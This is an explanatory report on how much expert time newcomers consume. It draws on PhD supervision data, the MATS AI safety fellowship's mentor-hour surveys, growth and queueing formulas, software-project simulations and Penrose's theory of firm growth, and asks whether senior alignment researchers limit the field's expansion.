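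Supervisors tend to think they benefit from supervising. Clegg and colleagues report that UK supervisors said it improved their own research. According to a 2019 US National Academies report cited in Nature, researchers who invest time in their students tend to lead more productive groups. Neither source can show what those researchers would otherwise have done with the time.

Co-authorship makes this loss especially hard to measure. Suppose a supervisor publishes three papers a year on her own. After taking on four students, she publishes one alone and four with them each year. Her total has risen from three to five. If each joint paper counts as half, her output is still three, and if only solo papers count, it has fallen to one. All three counts are correct, but none shows what she would have written without the students, especially if the joint papers use ideas she would otherwise have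 developed herself.

The retailer's records credited each program to the engineer who wrote it, so they showed when an experienced engineer's output fell. In biology, the average paper had more than nine authors, so a group head who no longer does experiments can still have a longer publication list every year. Cook and colleagues' paper counts show the net effect of adding people to a group, including the head's gains and losses.

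### Years to recover the time

A doctorate takes three or four years, long enough for most supervisors to benefit from the time they spend on training. The student may learn for a year before producing anything useful, but she can then publish for two or three years and help newer students. In a six-month project, the supervisor spends time on the most demanding part of the training, and the project ends before the student's work can make up for it.

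Limits of six or eight students also depend on the students arriving a few at a time. Suppose a student takes 100 hours of a supervisor's time in the first year, 55 in the second and 31 in the third, an average of 62 a year. A supervisor with two students in each year spends 372 hours a year on them, about a fifth of her working time. If all six arrive together, they take 600 hours in their first year, or a third of her working time, and the lab has no older students to show them how to use the equipment.

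Postdocs are the better choice when time is short, because they add more than twice as many papers as doctoral students and can supervise others. But a postdoc has already had years of another supervisor's time, and a fast-growing team can hire only as many as universities have already trained. Research fellowships of a few months are meant to get useful work from less experienced people much sooner, so mentors have to divide their time differently.

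## How do research fellowships divide a mentor's time?

MATS is a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from advanced AI. Fellows spend about twelve weeks in Berkeley or London on a research project, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. For summer 2026, its largest programme so far, MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its reports on earlier programmes include surveys of fellows and mentors, which give some idea of how much expert time a fellow takes.

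### Who helps a fellow each week

A fellow normally works forty hours a week on a project she plans with her mentor. They meet weekly to discuss results and decide what to try next. One mentor who studies AI control (ways of keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) goes through research logs in weekly one-hour meetings and usually answers written questions within two days. Another, who works on the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, meets each fellow alone for an hour and also holds a two-hour group meeting.

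Each fellow also has a research manager, who tracks progress, removes obstacles and coaches the fellow so that the mentor can keep to technical questions. In *About my Job*, a research manager in London describes meeting each fellow for about half an hour a week and spending another hour on follow-up. In the meeting they set goals and work out what to ask the mentor. Afterwards the research manager may comment on a draft, tidy notes for the mentor or help with a grant application. These times come mostly from the extension, a further period of research that fellows can apply for after the main programme. At an hour and a half each, 120 fellows would need 180 hours a week, or four and a half research managers with no other duties.

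Research managers don't have to be experts in the fellow's subject. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, asks for two to five years' experience in some mix of management, research, policy and mentoring. MATS can therefore choose from many people who couldn't mentor its fellows, although it pays research managers up to $180,000 a year in Berkeley.

MATS used to offer fellows coaching that it mostly kept separate from their mentors. In late 2023 it tried having a staff member ask each of mentor Ethan Perez's fellows every week about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for Perez, then send him a summary. According to MATS's report on its winter 2023–24 programme, Perez said these summaries gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS then made this research management its standard form of support.

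Fellows help each other too. They share offices, meals and often housing, and some project teams meet every day without their mentor. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical group that takes MATS fellows, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of her time working with other researchers or learning about their work. University labs also spread teaching over several people, but a doctoral student there can learn from someone two years ahead of her, whereas most of a MATS fellow's peers arrived the same week she did.

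### Hours promised and hours reported

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. In their report on summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues estimated that mentors often had only one or two hours a week to discuss the technical side of a fellow's research. ARC promises an hour and says two to three hours are "not uncommon." A research manager writes in *What I like about MATS and research management* that the default meeting lasts thirty minutes.

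These are promises and staff descriptions. The only survey figures are from winter 2023–24, when fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them, and an average of 3.0 hours because some mentors gave much more. The survey question probably covers messages as well as meetings, which would partly explain why the reported times exceed the thirty-minute default.

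Each fellow takes one to two hours of mentors' time a week, so 120 fellows take 120 to 240 hours, the equivalent of three to six experts working full-time. Divided among 100 mentors, that is 1.2 to 2.4 hours each, or 3 to 6 percent of a forty-hour week.

The average of 3.0 hours is a better basis for a total than the median because it includes all the hours of the few fellows who get a lot of help. It gives 360 hours a week, the equivalent of nine full-time experts. But fellows' reports can overcount mentors' time, since three fellows who meet a mentor together for an hour each report an hour, while the mentor spends only one. The reports can also undercount it on projects with two mentors, when both attend a meeting and the fellow reports the hour only once.

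These totals leave out the time spent choosing fellows. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application data. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest, and mentors then reviewed about 600 applicants in the main technical track. If each of them applied to three mentors, and each mentor spent twenty minutes on the application, the reviews would take 600 hours, or fifty hours a week over a twelve-week programme. Five hours per fellow for preparing meetings and reading drafts would add another fifty hours a week. With these invented allowances, the range of three to six experts becomes five and a half to eight and a half.

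Some mentors spend far more than twenty minutes. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, taught 30 applicants in a remote course of about a month. He then chose ten, mainly by their performance in a two-week research sprint. The other twenty also took up his time, although many such trainees say they learned a lot.

The fellowship needs many experts who each give a little time, because its projects range from the mathematics of neural networks to government policy. If six full-time experts replaced the 100 mentors, each would have twenty fellows and would know too little about most of their projects to judge them.

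### How MATS chooses mentors and gives them fellows

Researchers who want to mentor apply to MATS and say how many fellows they would take. According to MATS's account of its mentor selection, 87 people applied for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS planned for only 80. Twelve advisors from research groups, AI companies, policy institutes and funders rated the applicants they knew well enough to judge. MATS generally accepted those whose ratings averaged at least seven out of ten, and added some who averaged five to seven to cover a wider range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors.

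MATS then decided how many fellows each mentor could have, using the advisors' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings by earlier fellows and research managers. The previous winter, it had tried to assign each fellowship place to the mentor with whom it would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a new one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might do more good than an experienced mentor's eighth.

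MATS still didn't fill all its places. Some mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS offered them, and although MATS gave places to other mentors and called on its waiting list, it finished with 77 fellows. Rocket and colleagues had called mentor time the programme's limiting constraint in 2023, but they also wrote that funding limited the number of fellows. By the following year, researchers were offering to take almost three times as many fellows as MATS had places for, though those offers don't show how many of the researchers MATS turned down would have mentored well.

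The number of fellows per mentor has fallen as MATS has grown. The table's last column assumes that each fellow takes two hours a week and that nobody shares a meeting.

| MATS programme | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor | Hours a week for each mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 5.5 to 6.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
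| Summer 2026 (announced) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

(The winter 2023–24 report gives 20 mentors in its summary and names 23 later.)

MATS therefore grew mainly by adding mentors rather than by giving each one more fellows. Part of the fall in fellows per mentor may come from shared projects, since a fellow with two mentors lowers the ratio without getting twice the help. MATS also spreads fellows unevenly. In winter 2024–25, mentors had two fellows on average, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, because most fellows work under mentors who take several. Nanda has worked with about sixty fellows over the years.

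Fellows rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 in summer 2023 and 8.1 the next winter, so having one fewer fellow per mentor made no visible difference. But ratings this high leave little room for improvement, and the mentors weren't the same people in both seasons.

### What mentors give up and what they get

In a winter 2023–24 MATS survey, 74 percent of mentors said mentoring competed for time with research projects they were already pursuing outside MATS. Ninety-five percent said one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20 percent said it would have left less time for their other fellows. MATS didn't ask how many hours of research or how many papers the mentors gave up.

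Mentors most often said they had benefited by helping new researchers, gaining experience of mentoring and advancing AI safety or their own projects. But far fewer mentors said the programme had advanced their particular research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS attributes this to first-time mentors' high expectations of a ten-week programme. One mentor said the direct research output mattered less to him than learning to mentor, and that he would now take two or three summer interns instead of one or two. If his experience is common, a fellowship also increases the number of people who can teach, which counting mentors' hours does not measure.

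For other mentors, the main gain was the research. One mentor credited his fellows with a benchmarking project that nobody would otherwise have done, and another mentor credited fellows with a line of work on steering AI models by changing their internal activity. These mentors worked on problems close to their fellows' own, as did the mathematics professors who published solo papers more often when they gained students.

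### What fellows produced

In January 2026, MATS (2026) reported that it had supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021 and that its fellows had co-authored over 160 papers. It said that about 80 percent of alumni worked in AI safety or security and about 10 percent had helped to found an organisation or research team. In an earlier MATS survey, which only 46 percent of alumni answered, 78 percent of respondents described their work as alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) or the related field of control, and 29 percent were doing research independently, without a job at an organisation.

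Much of this work took longer than the main programme. MATS followed the 36 fellows from winter 2023–24 who continued for another four months. Most felt that in the first ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. By the end of the extension, about 75 percent had published something, such as a paper, a blog post or a set of programs. Mentors usually gave less time during the extension, and fellows found research managers more helpful than before.

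At two hours a week for twelve weeks, a fellow takes 24 hours of a mentor's time. The six-month extension, at one hour a week, would more than double that, so anyone who compares the papers with the mentors' hours has to count both periods.

Anthropic also runs a fellowship. It planned a pilot with 10 to 15 fellows, each matched with company researchers for six months, about as long as the MATS main programme and extension together lasted in 2024. In the terms for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reports that over 80 percent of earlier fellows produced papers. That looks slightly better than the MATS figure of 75 percent, which also counts blog posts and programs and covers only fellows accepted for an extension. But Anthropic pays for about $15,000 of computing a month, and a small group picked by a leading AI company may do well with very little guidance. The share of fellows who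 produce papers does not measure how many hours their mentors spent.

### Mentoring or selection?

MATS made offers to about 120 of its 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. People selected this way would often do well without the fellowship. In summer 2023, half the fellows said they might otherwise have done research independently, and 41 percent said they might have worked at a technology company (they could choose more than one answer). Of the 17 who answered an optional question, nine thought their time would have been somewhat less useful without MATS, and eight thought much less useful.

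Fellows' applications don't predict mentors' later ratings of them well. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, application information explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The analysis attributes much of the rest to what happens after admission, such as how well the fellow and mentor suit each other and how the project goes.

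Selection may still matter a lot despite this result. The analysis could include only people MATS had admitted, who were probably similar on whatever MATS had used to choose them. Scores on a programming test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The test might still have separated the fellows from most of the people MATS rejected.

The measures of success also correlate only weakly with each other. MATS has reviewers grade a research plan from each fellow. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that the rank correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts, and that the grades had almost no relation to later publications. With such noisy measures, even a large effect of mentoring could be hard to detect.

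Fellows disagree about how much their mentors mattered. In summer 2023, 61 percent of fellows credited their mentor with at least half the value of the programme, and estimates ranged from 10 percent to over 90. The next winter, 38 percent called mentorship the most valuable part, and half of the rest chose their peers. In MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, the 123 alumni who chose to answer a survey mostly credited MATS with connections and a stronger CV, and less often with teaching them skills directly. Connections and a stronger CV help people get jobs in AI safety, but providing them doesn't take much of a mentor's time.

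The sales-centre experiment is a reason for caution, because mentoring had no measurable effect on volunteers there, and all MATS fellows are volunteers. In 2026 MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list, and it has described the applicants it narrowly rejects as generally quite talented. If it chose by lottery among applicants near the cut-off and followed those accepted and those rejected for two years, it could measure what the fellowship adds. It would also have to vary the mentors' hours to isolate the effect of mentoring.

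### Why do fellows take so few hours?

Two to three hours a week is far less than the ten that Larson assumes for a new engineer, and less than half of the seven that American employers reported for an average recruit in 1992. This may be because support staff and careful selection save mentors time, or because a fellow on an independent project needs less expert help than a new hire joining a team's urgent work.

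The surveys suggest that research managers save mentors a little time. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. The average was about nine hours, which is still less than an hour a week. Fellows together reported gaining about 1,200 hours, compared with 130 for mentors. When MATS asked mentors whether they would otherwise have given this help themselves, 57 percent said "probably not." Research managers seem mostly to provide help that fellows would have gone without. They may save mentors more time than mentors realise, since mentors don't see the questions that fellows take to research managers instead.

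Careful selection could save more mentor time. In winter 2023–24, 28 percent of fellows had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 40 percent had a perfect score on the programming test. Other people had already spent years teaching these fellows. MATS wrote that it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one because mentors have so little time. But nobody has compared the hours that stronger and weaker fellows need, so the size of this saving is unknown.

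Independent projects can take less of a mentor's time because nobody else is waiting for the result, so the mentor can leave the details to the fellow. A fellow's faulty experiment delays only her own project, whereas an engineer who makes a similar mistake in shared code may stop her whole team. About half the fellows in summer 2023 said their mentor discussed only the broad outline of the work. Doctoral students also have their own projects, and their supervisors in the UK report giving them little more than an hour a week.

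Anthropic's fellows pursue the company's research priorities, but they mainly use openly available models and services outside the company, so they have less need to learn its internal code and tools, which take up much of a new employee's first months. ARC's fellows work on the group's own research programme, usually in its offices, and commonly spend two to three hours a week with a mentor. This fits the idea that closer involvement takes more expert time, but ARC's research is also unusually mathematical and may take longer to explain.

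Low hours may also mean that fellows get less help than they could use. Among fellows who used the coaching service in summer 2023, 55 percent thought their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't have given them more time if they had asked. MATS has noticed that some hesitate to ask because the mentor's opinion decides whether they can continue. One fellow in the next programme met a remote mentor for twenty to thirty minutes a week towards the end, and did the project mostly alone, with help from others. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from one of the other participants and a research manager.

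Research managers save too little time to account for the gap between fellows and new engineers. Selection and independence probably explain more of it, but they are hard to separate because fellowships combine them. An organisation that hires one of its former fellows could learn something by logging the time others spend on her before and after the move. If her mentor spent two hours a week on her during the fellowship and her colleagues spend eight once she joins their team, her ability can't explain the difference.

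## What happens to expert time as a team grows faster?

A mentor can usually spare two hours a week for a research fellow, and perhaps ten for a new engineer. Whether a whole team can afford this much help depends on how many newcomers it has for each expert:

expert-time share = (newcomers × weekly hours each one needs) / (experts × weekly working hours)

Suppose a team has 20 experts who each work 40 hours a week, or 800 hours in total, and each newcomer needs 6 hours of expert time a week. Then 10 newcomers take 60 hours a week, or 7.5 percent of the experts' time, 20 take 15 percent, and 60 take 45 percent.

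Only the six-hour figure is supported by any measurement, as it is close to the averages in the surveys of American employers. Engineers may need more time. At Larson's figure of ten hours, the shares would be 12.5, 25 and 75 percent.

### From growth rate to workload

Suppose newcomers take six months to ramp up and nobody leaves. A team of 100 that doubles every year had about 71 people six months ago. Those 71 are now trained and the other 29 are newcomers, so there are 0.41 newcomers for each trained person. A team of 100 that doubles every six months had only 50 people six months ago, so it now has one newcomer for each trained person. With a ramp-up time of R months and a doubling time of D months, the general formula is:

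newcomers per trained person = 2^(R/D) − 1

If each newcomer takes six hours and every trained person can teach, newcomers take 6 percent of trained people's time in the first team and 15 percent in the second. But someone can do their own work well without being able to teach it or judge other people's work. If only one in four trained people can teach, they spend about 25 percent of their time on newcomers in the first team and 60 percent in the second.

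| Team doubles every | Ramp-up time | Newcomers per trained person | Time taken if every trained person teaches | Time taken if one in four teaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 0.19 | 3% | 11% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 0.41 | 6% | 25% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1.00 | 15% | 60% |
| 1 year | 12 months | 1.00 | 15% | 60% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.00 | 45% | 180% |

A longer ramp-up adds as much work as faster growth, and companies may underestimate how long ramp-up takes. According to *Engineering onboarding programs*, engineering leaders publicly say that new engineers take three to six months to ramp up, but generally believe it takes longer. In the last row, teachers would need 72 hours a week. Even if teachers did nothing else, newcomers would get little more than half the help they need and would probably take even longer to ramp up.

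The table may overstate the work because the employers' estimates cover only the first three months. If help falls from six hours a week to two after that, the teachers' shares for a six-month ramp-up drop from 25 to 17 percent when the team doubles every year, and from 60 to 43 percent when it doubles every six months.

It may also understate the work, because it assumes that a quarter of newcomers can teach as soon as they finish their own ramp-up. Suppose instead that everyone starts teaching after two years at the company. In a company that doubles every year, a quarter of the staff have been there that long. Each of them has 1.2 newcomers to teach, which takes 18 percent of their time. In a company that doubles every six months, only one employee in sixteen can teach. Each would have eight newcomers, which would take 48 hours a week.

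Any team that wants to give newcomers full help therefore has a maximum growth rate. If one in four trained people can teach, and each can spend half her time on it, a team with a six-month ramp-up can double no faster than about every seven months.

Interviewing lowers that limit. At Larson's rate of ten phone screens per recruit, and two hours per screen, each recruit takes 20 hours. A company of 100 that doubles every six months hires about 2.7 people a week, which takes 53 hours. If the same quarter of trained people do the interviewing, each spends another 4.3 hours a week, and newcomers and candidates together take up about 71 percent of each interviewer's time. In a company that doubles every year, the share rises only from 25 to 29 percent. Later rounds of interviews would add to both figures.

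### When does a newcomer repay the time?

Suppose a newcomer's output rises linearly from zero to that of a trained colleague over 26 weeks. After t weeks, she has done as much work as a trained colleague does in t²/52 weeks, or 13 weeks' worth by week 26. From then on, she does a full week's worth every week. Mentoring her takes a fifth of her mentor's time for the first 12 weeks, or 2.4 weeks in total.

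If an hour of the mentor's work is worth the same as an hour of any trained colleague's, the newcomer's work makes up for the mentor's lost time after about 10 weeks, before the mentoring ends. But the mentor's hour may be worth more.

| Value of one mentor hour, in trained hours | Cost of mentoring, in trained weeks | Furthest the team falls behind | Cost repaid after | Net gain or loss at week 26 |
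|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.5 weeks' work | 10 weeks | +10.6 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.4 weeks' work | 19 weeks | +5.8 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 21.2 weeks' work | 37 weeks | −11.0 |

All of these inputs are guesses. The value of the mentor's hour matters most and is the hardest to measure. It probably rises with the number of newcomers, because a sensible mentor gives up her least important work first. The fifth newcomer therefore takes her away from more valuable work than the first, even if both need the same number of hours.

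The calculation also assumes that every recruit becomes productive. *How Green Was My Labor* (Johnstone, 2024) describes two hiring surges at Boeing. In the 1990s, the company hired 32,000 workers in 18 months and gave them five weeks of instruction before they started. Executives conceded that many still weren't fully prepared. Thirty years earlier, when production of the 747 began, fewer than half of Boeing's recruits became normally productive workers.

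If half the recruits in the example never produced anything, the team would take 16, 27 or 61 weeks to make up for the expert time spent on mentoring, instead of 10, 19 or 37. Factory work differs from software or research, and most companies would stop mentoring a hopeless recruit before week 12. But any employer that has to fill thousands of jobs quickly will probably be less selective than usual.

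### Waiting for an answer

Newcomers also lose time while they wait for an expert who is helping somebody else. The simplest model of a queue has one expert who answers questions in the order they arrive. Questions arrive at random times, and some take much longer to answer than others. If the expert is busy for a fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of her time, the average wait before she starts on a question is:

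average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average time to answer a question

If a question takes an expert half an hour on average, newcomers wait half an hour when she is busy 50 percent of the time, two hours at 80 percent, and four and a half hours at 90 percent. Going from 80 to 90 percent adds only an eighth to her workload but halves the spare time she needs to catch up after several questions arrive together.

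Waiting therefore grows faster than the expert-time share. If the expert drops her own work whenever somebody asks a question, ρ is the share of her time that newcomers take. When that share rises from 25 to 60 percent, as in the growth example, it grows by a factor of 2.4, but the average wait grows by a factor of 4.5. If she finishes what she is doing before she answers, she can concentrate better, but the newcomers wait longer.

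The formula overstates waits when the expert is almost fully busy, because people waiting for an answer ask fewer new questions. It understates them if questions arrive in bunches, as they may when ten people start on the same Monday and get stuck at the same step. The formula is purely mathematical and uses no data from real teams. Shape of Code looked for data on training effort in software projects and found none. It suggests that a project that adds many people at once could stop making progress because of many small delays as people wait for each other's work.

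Experts who can answer the same questions can shorten the wait by sharing one queue. If two experts are each busy 80 percent of the time, newcomers wait 1.8 times the length of an average answer with a shared queue, compared with four times with separate queues. Sharing doesn't help with questions that only one of the experts can answer.

Larson similarly recommends that engineers take turns answering questions while everybody else learns to refuse interruptions, which he admits is uncomfortable because people like to help. A reader of Shape of Code suggests giving all newcomers' questions to one experienced person so that the rest can work undisturbed. However, if each newcomer needs six hours a week, seven would need 42 hours a week from that person.

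### A simulated software project

Abdel-Hamid (1984) combined hiring, training, communication and deadlines in a computer simulation of a software project for an MIT doctoral thesis, *The dynamics of software development project management*. Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later published a book about the model. Han (1997) lists the model's equations in *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*.

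In that version, each newcomer takes 20 percent of an experienced person's time and works at half her speed. A newcomer therefore adds a net 0.3 of an experienced person's output from the first day, so training alone never makes a project later. After 80 working days on average, the newcomer counts as experienced. Managers allow up to three newcomers for each experienced person. At that limit, training takes 60 percent of the experienced person's time, and the four together do the work of 1.9 experienced people.

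The model assumes that communication reduces output by 6 percent in a team of 10, 24 percent in a team of 20, and 54 percent in a team of 30. Twenty trained people therefore produce as much as 15.2 people working without this loss, while thirty produce as much as 13.8. A company can avoid some of the loss by splitting into smaller teams. The model also assumes that a workforce made up entirely of newcomers makes twice as many errors per task as an experienced one.

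Other models of the same problem use quite different numbers. One is McGill University's exercise for students, *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development*.

| | Trainer's time for each newcomer | Duration | Total for each newcomer | Newcomer's output during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han's listing of the model | 20% | 80 working days on average | 16 days | Half of an experienced person's |
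| McGill University | 25% | 20 days | 5 days | Two-thirds |
| Larson | 25% | 6 to 12 months | 33 to 65 days | One-third |

The 92 hours that American employers reported for 1992 come to about 12 days over three months, which is closest to Abdel-Hamid's figure. The trainer's weekly time varies little between the rows, but the length of the training varies a lot. A team that wants to predict how much expert time its training will take should therefore first find out how long its newcomers need help.

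The simulation's assumptions also provide a check on the growth example. In the simulation, people leave after 673 working days on average, so even a team that isn't growing has to train replacements. Under these assumptions, with steady growth, newcomers would take about 7 percent of experienced people's time in a team that doubles every year and 12 percent in one that doubles every six months, compared with 6 and 15 percent in the growth example. The results are close partly because newcomers in the simulation need more help each week but for less time.

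### Testing the simulation on a NASA project

Abdel-Hamid developed the model from a field study of project managers in five organisations, then tested it on a sixth, NASA, which had built software to control a satellite (*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation*, 1990). NASA had planned for 1,100 man-days of work over 320 working days, but the project took 2,200 man-days and 380 days. The program was 50% larger than planned, and managers kept adding people until late in the project because the software had to be ready 90 days before launch. The simulation closely reproduced the changes in staffing, cost and schedule.

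He then reran the project with different initial estimates. In both of the following runs, the simulated managers aimed to finish in 237 days.

| Initial estimate of the work | Staffing | Finished after | Actual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 man-days | Large team from early on | 243 days | 3,516 man-days |
| 1,305 man-days | Small team, with many people added late | 316 days | 2,588 man-days |

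The team that was large from early on finished 73 days sooner but used 36 percent more work. Part of the extra work may be waste, since under the model's assumptions people with spare time take longer breaks or add unneeded features. In further runs with a 380-day schedule, the project that used the least work started with an estimate of 1,900 man-days and used 234 fewer man-days than NASA had. Lower estimates led to more work in the end, because managers started with too few people and had to hire in a hurry.

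The model's close match with NASA's records doesn't confirm the training figures. The model has more than 100 causal links, so an error in one assumption could offset an error in another. NASA's records of total staff and total cost also don't show how many hours experienced people spent on newcomers. The 20 percent and 80 days are probably managers' judgements, and the values in Han's listing may differ from those Abdel-Hamid used for the NASA project.

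Abdel-Hamid (1989) also used the simulation in *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation*, and found that the rates at which people left, joined and learned the work raised a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60 percent. These simulated increases include the loss of people who quit as well as the cost of training.

### Larson's company that doubles every six months

*Productivity in the age of hypergrowth* doesn't explain how a company ends up with two newcomers for each trained engineer. Under the growth formula, a company that doubles every six months reaches that ratio if newcomers take about nine and a half months to ramp up, which is within the six to twelve months Larson assumes. His near-worst case is therefore realistic at that growth rate, if his ramp-up time is right.

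Larson's estimate that each interviewer spends three to four hours a week on interviews looks too high, though. Ten two-hour interviews for each existing engineer come to 20 hours over six months. If only a third of the engineers do them, each spends 60 hours, or about 2.3 hours a week. Later rounds of interviews could account for the difference.

Larson's three engineers do little more work than one trained engineer would, but if the company keeps doubling its headcount every six months with the same ratio of newcomers to trained engineers, its total output doubles at the same rate. If hiring stopped and everyone finished training, the same people could produce almost three times as much. A stable team that suddenly starts growing this fast is in greater danger, because it takes on most of the training at once and has to wait for the benefit.

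Growth also creates work unrelated to teaching. As traffic grows, the company has to replace systems that can no longer handle the load, and every team has to move its programs to the new ones. Larson calculates that four such moves a year, at a week each, reduce the output of a team of eight by about 1 percent. If each move takes a month, the loss rises to about 4 percent. If only trained engineers can do the work, and they are a third of the team, the month-long moves take about an eighth of their time.

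One of his remedies is to let a single team hire until it has about eight engineers, then move the hiring to another team while the first settles down. This gives some teams long periods without newcomers, but it doesn't reduce total teaching hours. While a team is hiring, its experts have more to do, so its newcomers may wait longer for answers.

Larson also imagines cutting the training time to four weeks. In a company that doubles every six months, this would leave only 0.11 newcomers for each trained engineer. If each newcomer needs six hours of teaching a week and one trained engineer in four teaches, this would take about 7 percent of the teachers' time instead of 60. But newcomers would have to learn everything with 24 hours of teaching instead of the 156 in the six-month version. Fitting all 156 hours into four weeks would take 44 percent of the teachers' time. Most of the saving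 therefore has to come from needing less teaching, for example through better documentation or simpler systems. Larson says he has little evidence on how well training programmes work.

### Penrose's limit on a firm's growth

The economist Edith Penrose made a similar argument about managers in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A firm can hire as many outside managers as it can pay for, but they need time from managers who already know the firm. If the firm keeps growing fast, its existing managers have too little time left to run it well. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* explains that a sensible firm therefore slows down after a period of rapid growth. Economists call this slowdown the Penrose effect.

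Han describes People Express, an airline that didn't slow its growth in time. It combined rapid growth with intensive training, and Han blames its failure on having too many inexperienced employees and spending too much time training them. Her account is brief and doesn't consider other causes, such as competition.

The largest recent test of Penrose's idea supports the slowdown but doesn't show what causes it. *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) used records of 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019 to repeat an earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms, which had also found a slowdown. It measured organic growth, which is staff growth that doesn't come from buying other firms. A firm that grew 10 percentage points faster than usual in one year typically grew 4.4 points slower the next, if its size and other characteristics stayed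 the same.

Some of this slowdown probably comes from the method. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues compared each firm with its own average over about four years, so any year above the average must be offset by others below it. With four years of data, a firm whose growth varied purely by chance would appear to slow by about 2.5 points after growing 10 points faster than usual. The rest of the slowdown may have causes other than a shortage of managers' time. A firm that has just filled its vacancies has less reason to hire, and it may already have taken the easiest opportunities to expand. The data include the number of employees but not how managers spent their hours.

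The effect was weaker in large firms (3.0 points) than in small ones (5.0 points). Large firms may have more experienced managers to spare, but small firms also grow in bigger steps. One hire expands a ten-person company by 10 percent.

Lai (2025), in *The Penrose Effect in a Global Semiconductor Industry*, found a similar pattern among 163 semiconductor firms. Those that expanded rapidly in one period tended to stagnate in the next, which Lai links to a shortage of managerial experience. Semiconductor firms are more like software teams than the average Dutch firm is, but this study is also about the growth of whole firms rather than single teams.

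Buying another company could be a way around the limit, because the new employees arrive with managers who already know their work. Swedish firms that bought others grew faster organically the next year, but Dutch firms grew slightly slower at first and faster only after two to four years. The initial slowdown was stronger in small and young firms, which probably have less experience absorbing other companies. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found the largest later gains when the two companies were in moderately related industries. A team that takes over another team may also gain experts who can teach, but its own experts still have to explain how the two groups' work fits together.

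*The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* supports Penrose's explanation more directly, because it covers the supply of experienced people. Japanese firms that sent more of their own staff to their American operations were better able to keep growing from one period to the next, as were firms with more experience at home before they entered the American market. Penrose's theory predicts this if experienced managers limit growth. But the firms may have sent more staff to the operations they already expected to grow.

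## Are senior alignment researchers the limit on a surge?

Penrose argued that a firm's experienced managers limit how fast it can grow. Many people who hire for AI safety believe that senior researchers limit their field in the same way. This limit would matter most in a surge, when many people quickly join urgent work, because nobody can train new experts in a few weeks. If expert time is the limit, more of it would raise total output, while more money, computing or newcomers would add little.

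### How to recognise the limit

One sign that senior researchers are the limit would be organisations leaving funded places empty and turning away candidates they want because nobody can supervise them. A large number of rejected applicants isn't enough to show this, since the organisations might have found them too weak however much supervision was available.

Another sign would be a queue for experts' decisions, for example if finished experiments wait two weeks for someone to judge whether the result is real. But a queue can also build up because one person insists on approving everything. In that case the team needs to delegate more, and hiring another expert may not help.

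The most direct test is to add one person and measure the change in output. Suppose a team completes 20 sound projects a year. If adding a newcomer leaves the total at 20, because her questions delay everyone else's work, but adding an expert raises it to 24, then experts are the limit. If adding either one raised the total to 21, the team would have no particular shortage of experts. No AI safety organisation seems to have published a comparison like this, so the evidence comes from interviews and from companies' accounts of their own work.

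### What hiring managers report

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Technical organisations described a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even when they had money to hire, each senior researcher could guide only a limited number of juniors before quality fell.

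As a result, these organisations hire very selectively. They look for people who can set their own research agenda and contribute straight away, and they trust a candidate most if someone they know has already worked with her. Some found that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who did well only under close supervision.

Supervisors weren't the limit everywhere. Some larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount rules stopped them. An extra expert wouldn't have helped them grow until those rules changed.

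The interviews support the claim that funded organisations lack supervisors, but they don't show how many positions went unfilled for that reason. Organisations might also be selective because a bad hire is hard to undo. MATS Research describes its findings as a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study. It also trains newcomers and asks for donations, which gives it a reason to stress how much organisations need well-prepared people. But a shortage of supervisors would make it harder for its graduates to find jobs, so MATS had little to gain by inventing one.

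The fellowship's own records suggest that senior researchers are not the limit, since they offered to take far more fellows in winter 2024–25 than the fellowship had places for. But a fellow needs two or three hours of a mentor's time a week for a few months, and a mentor who can spare that may be unable to supervise a permanent employee.

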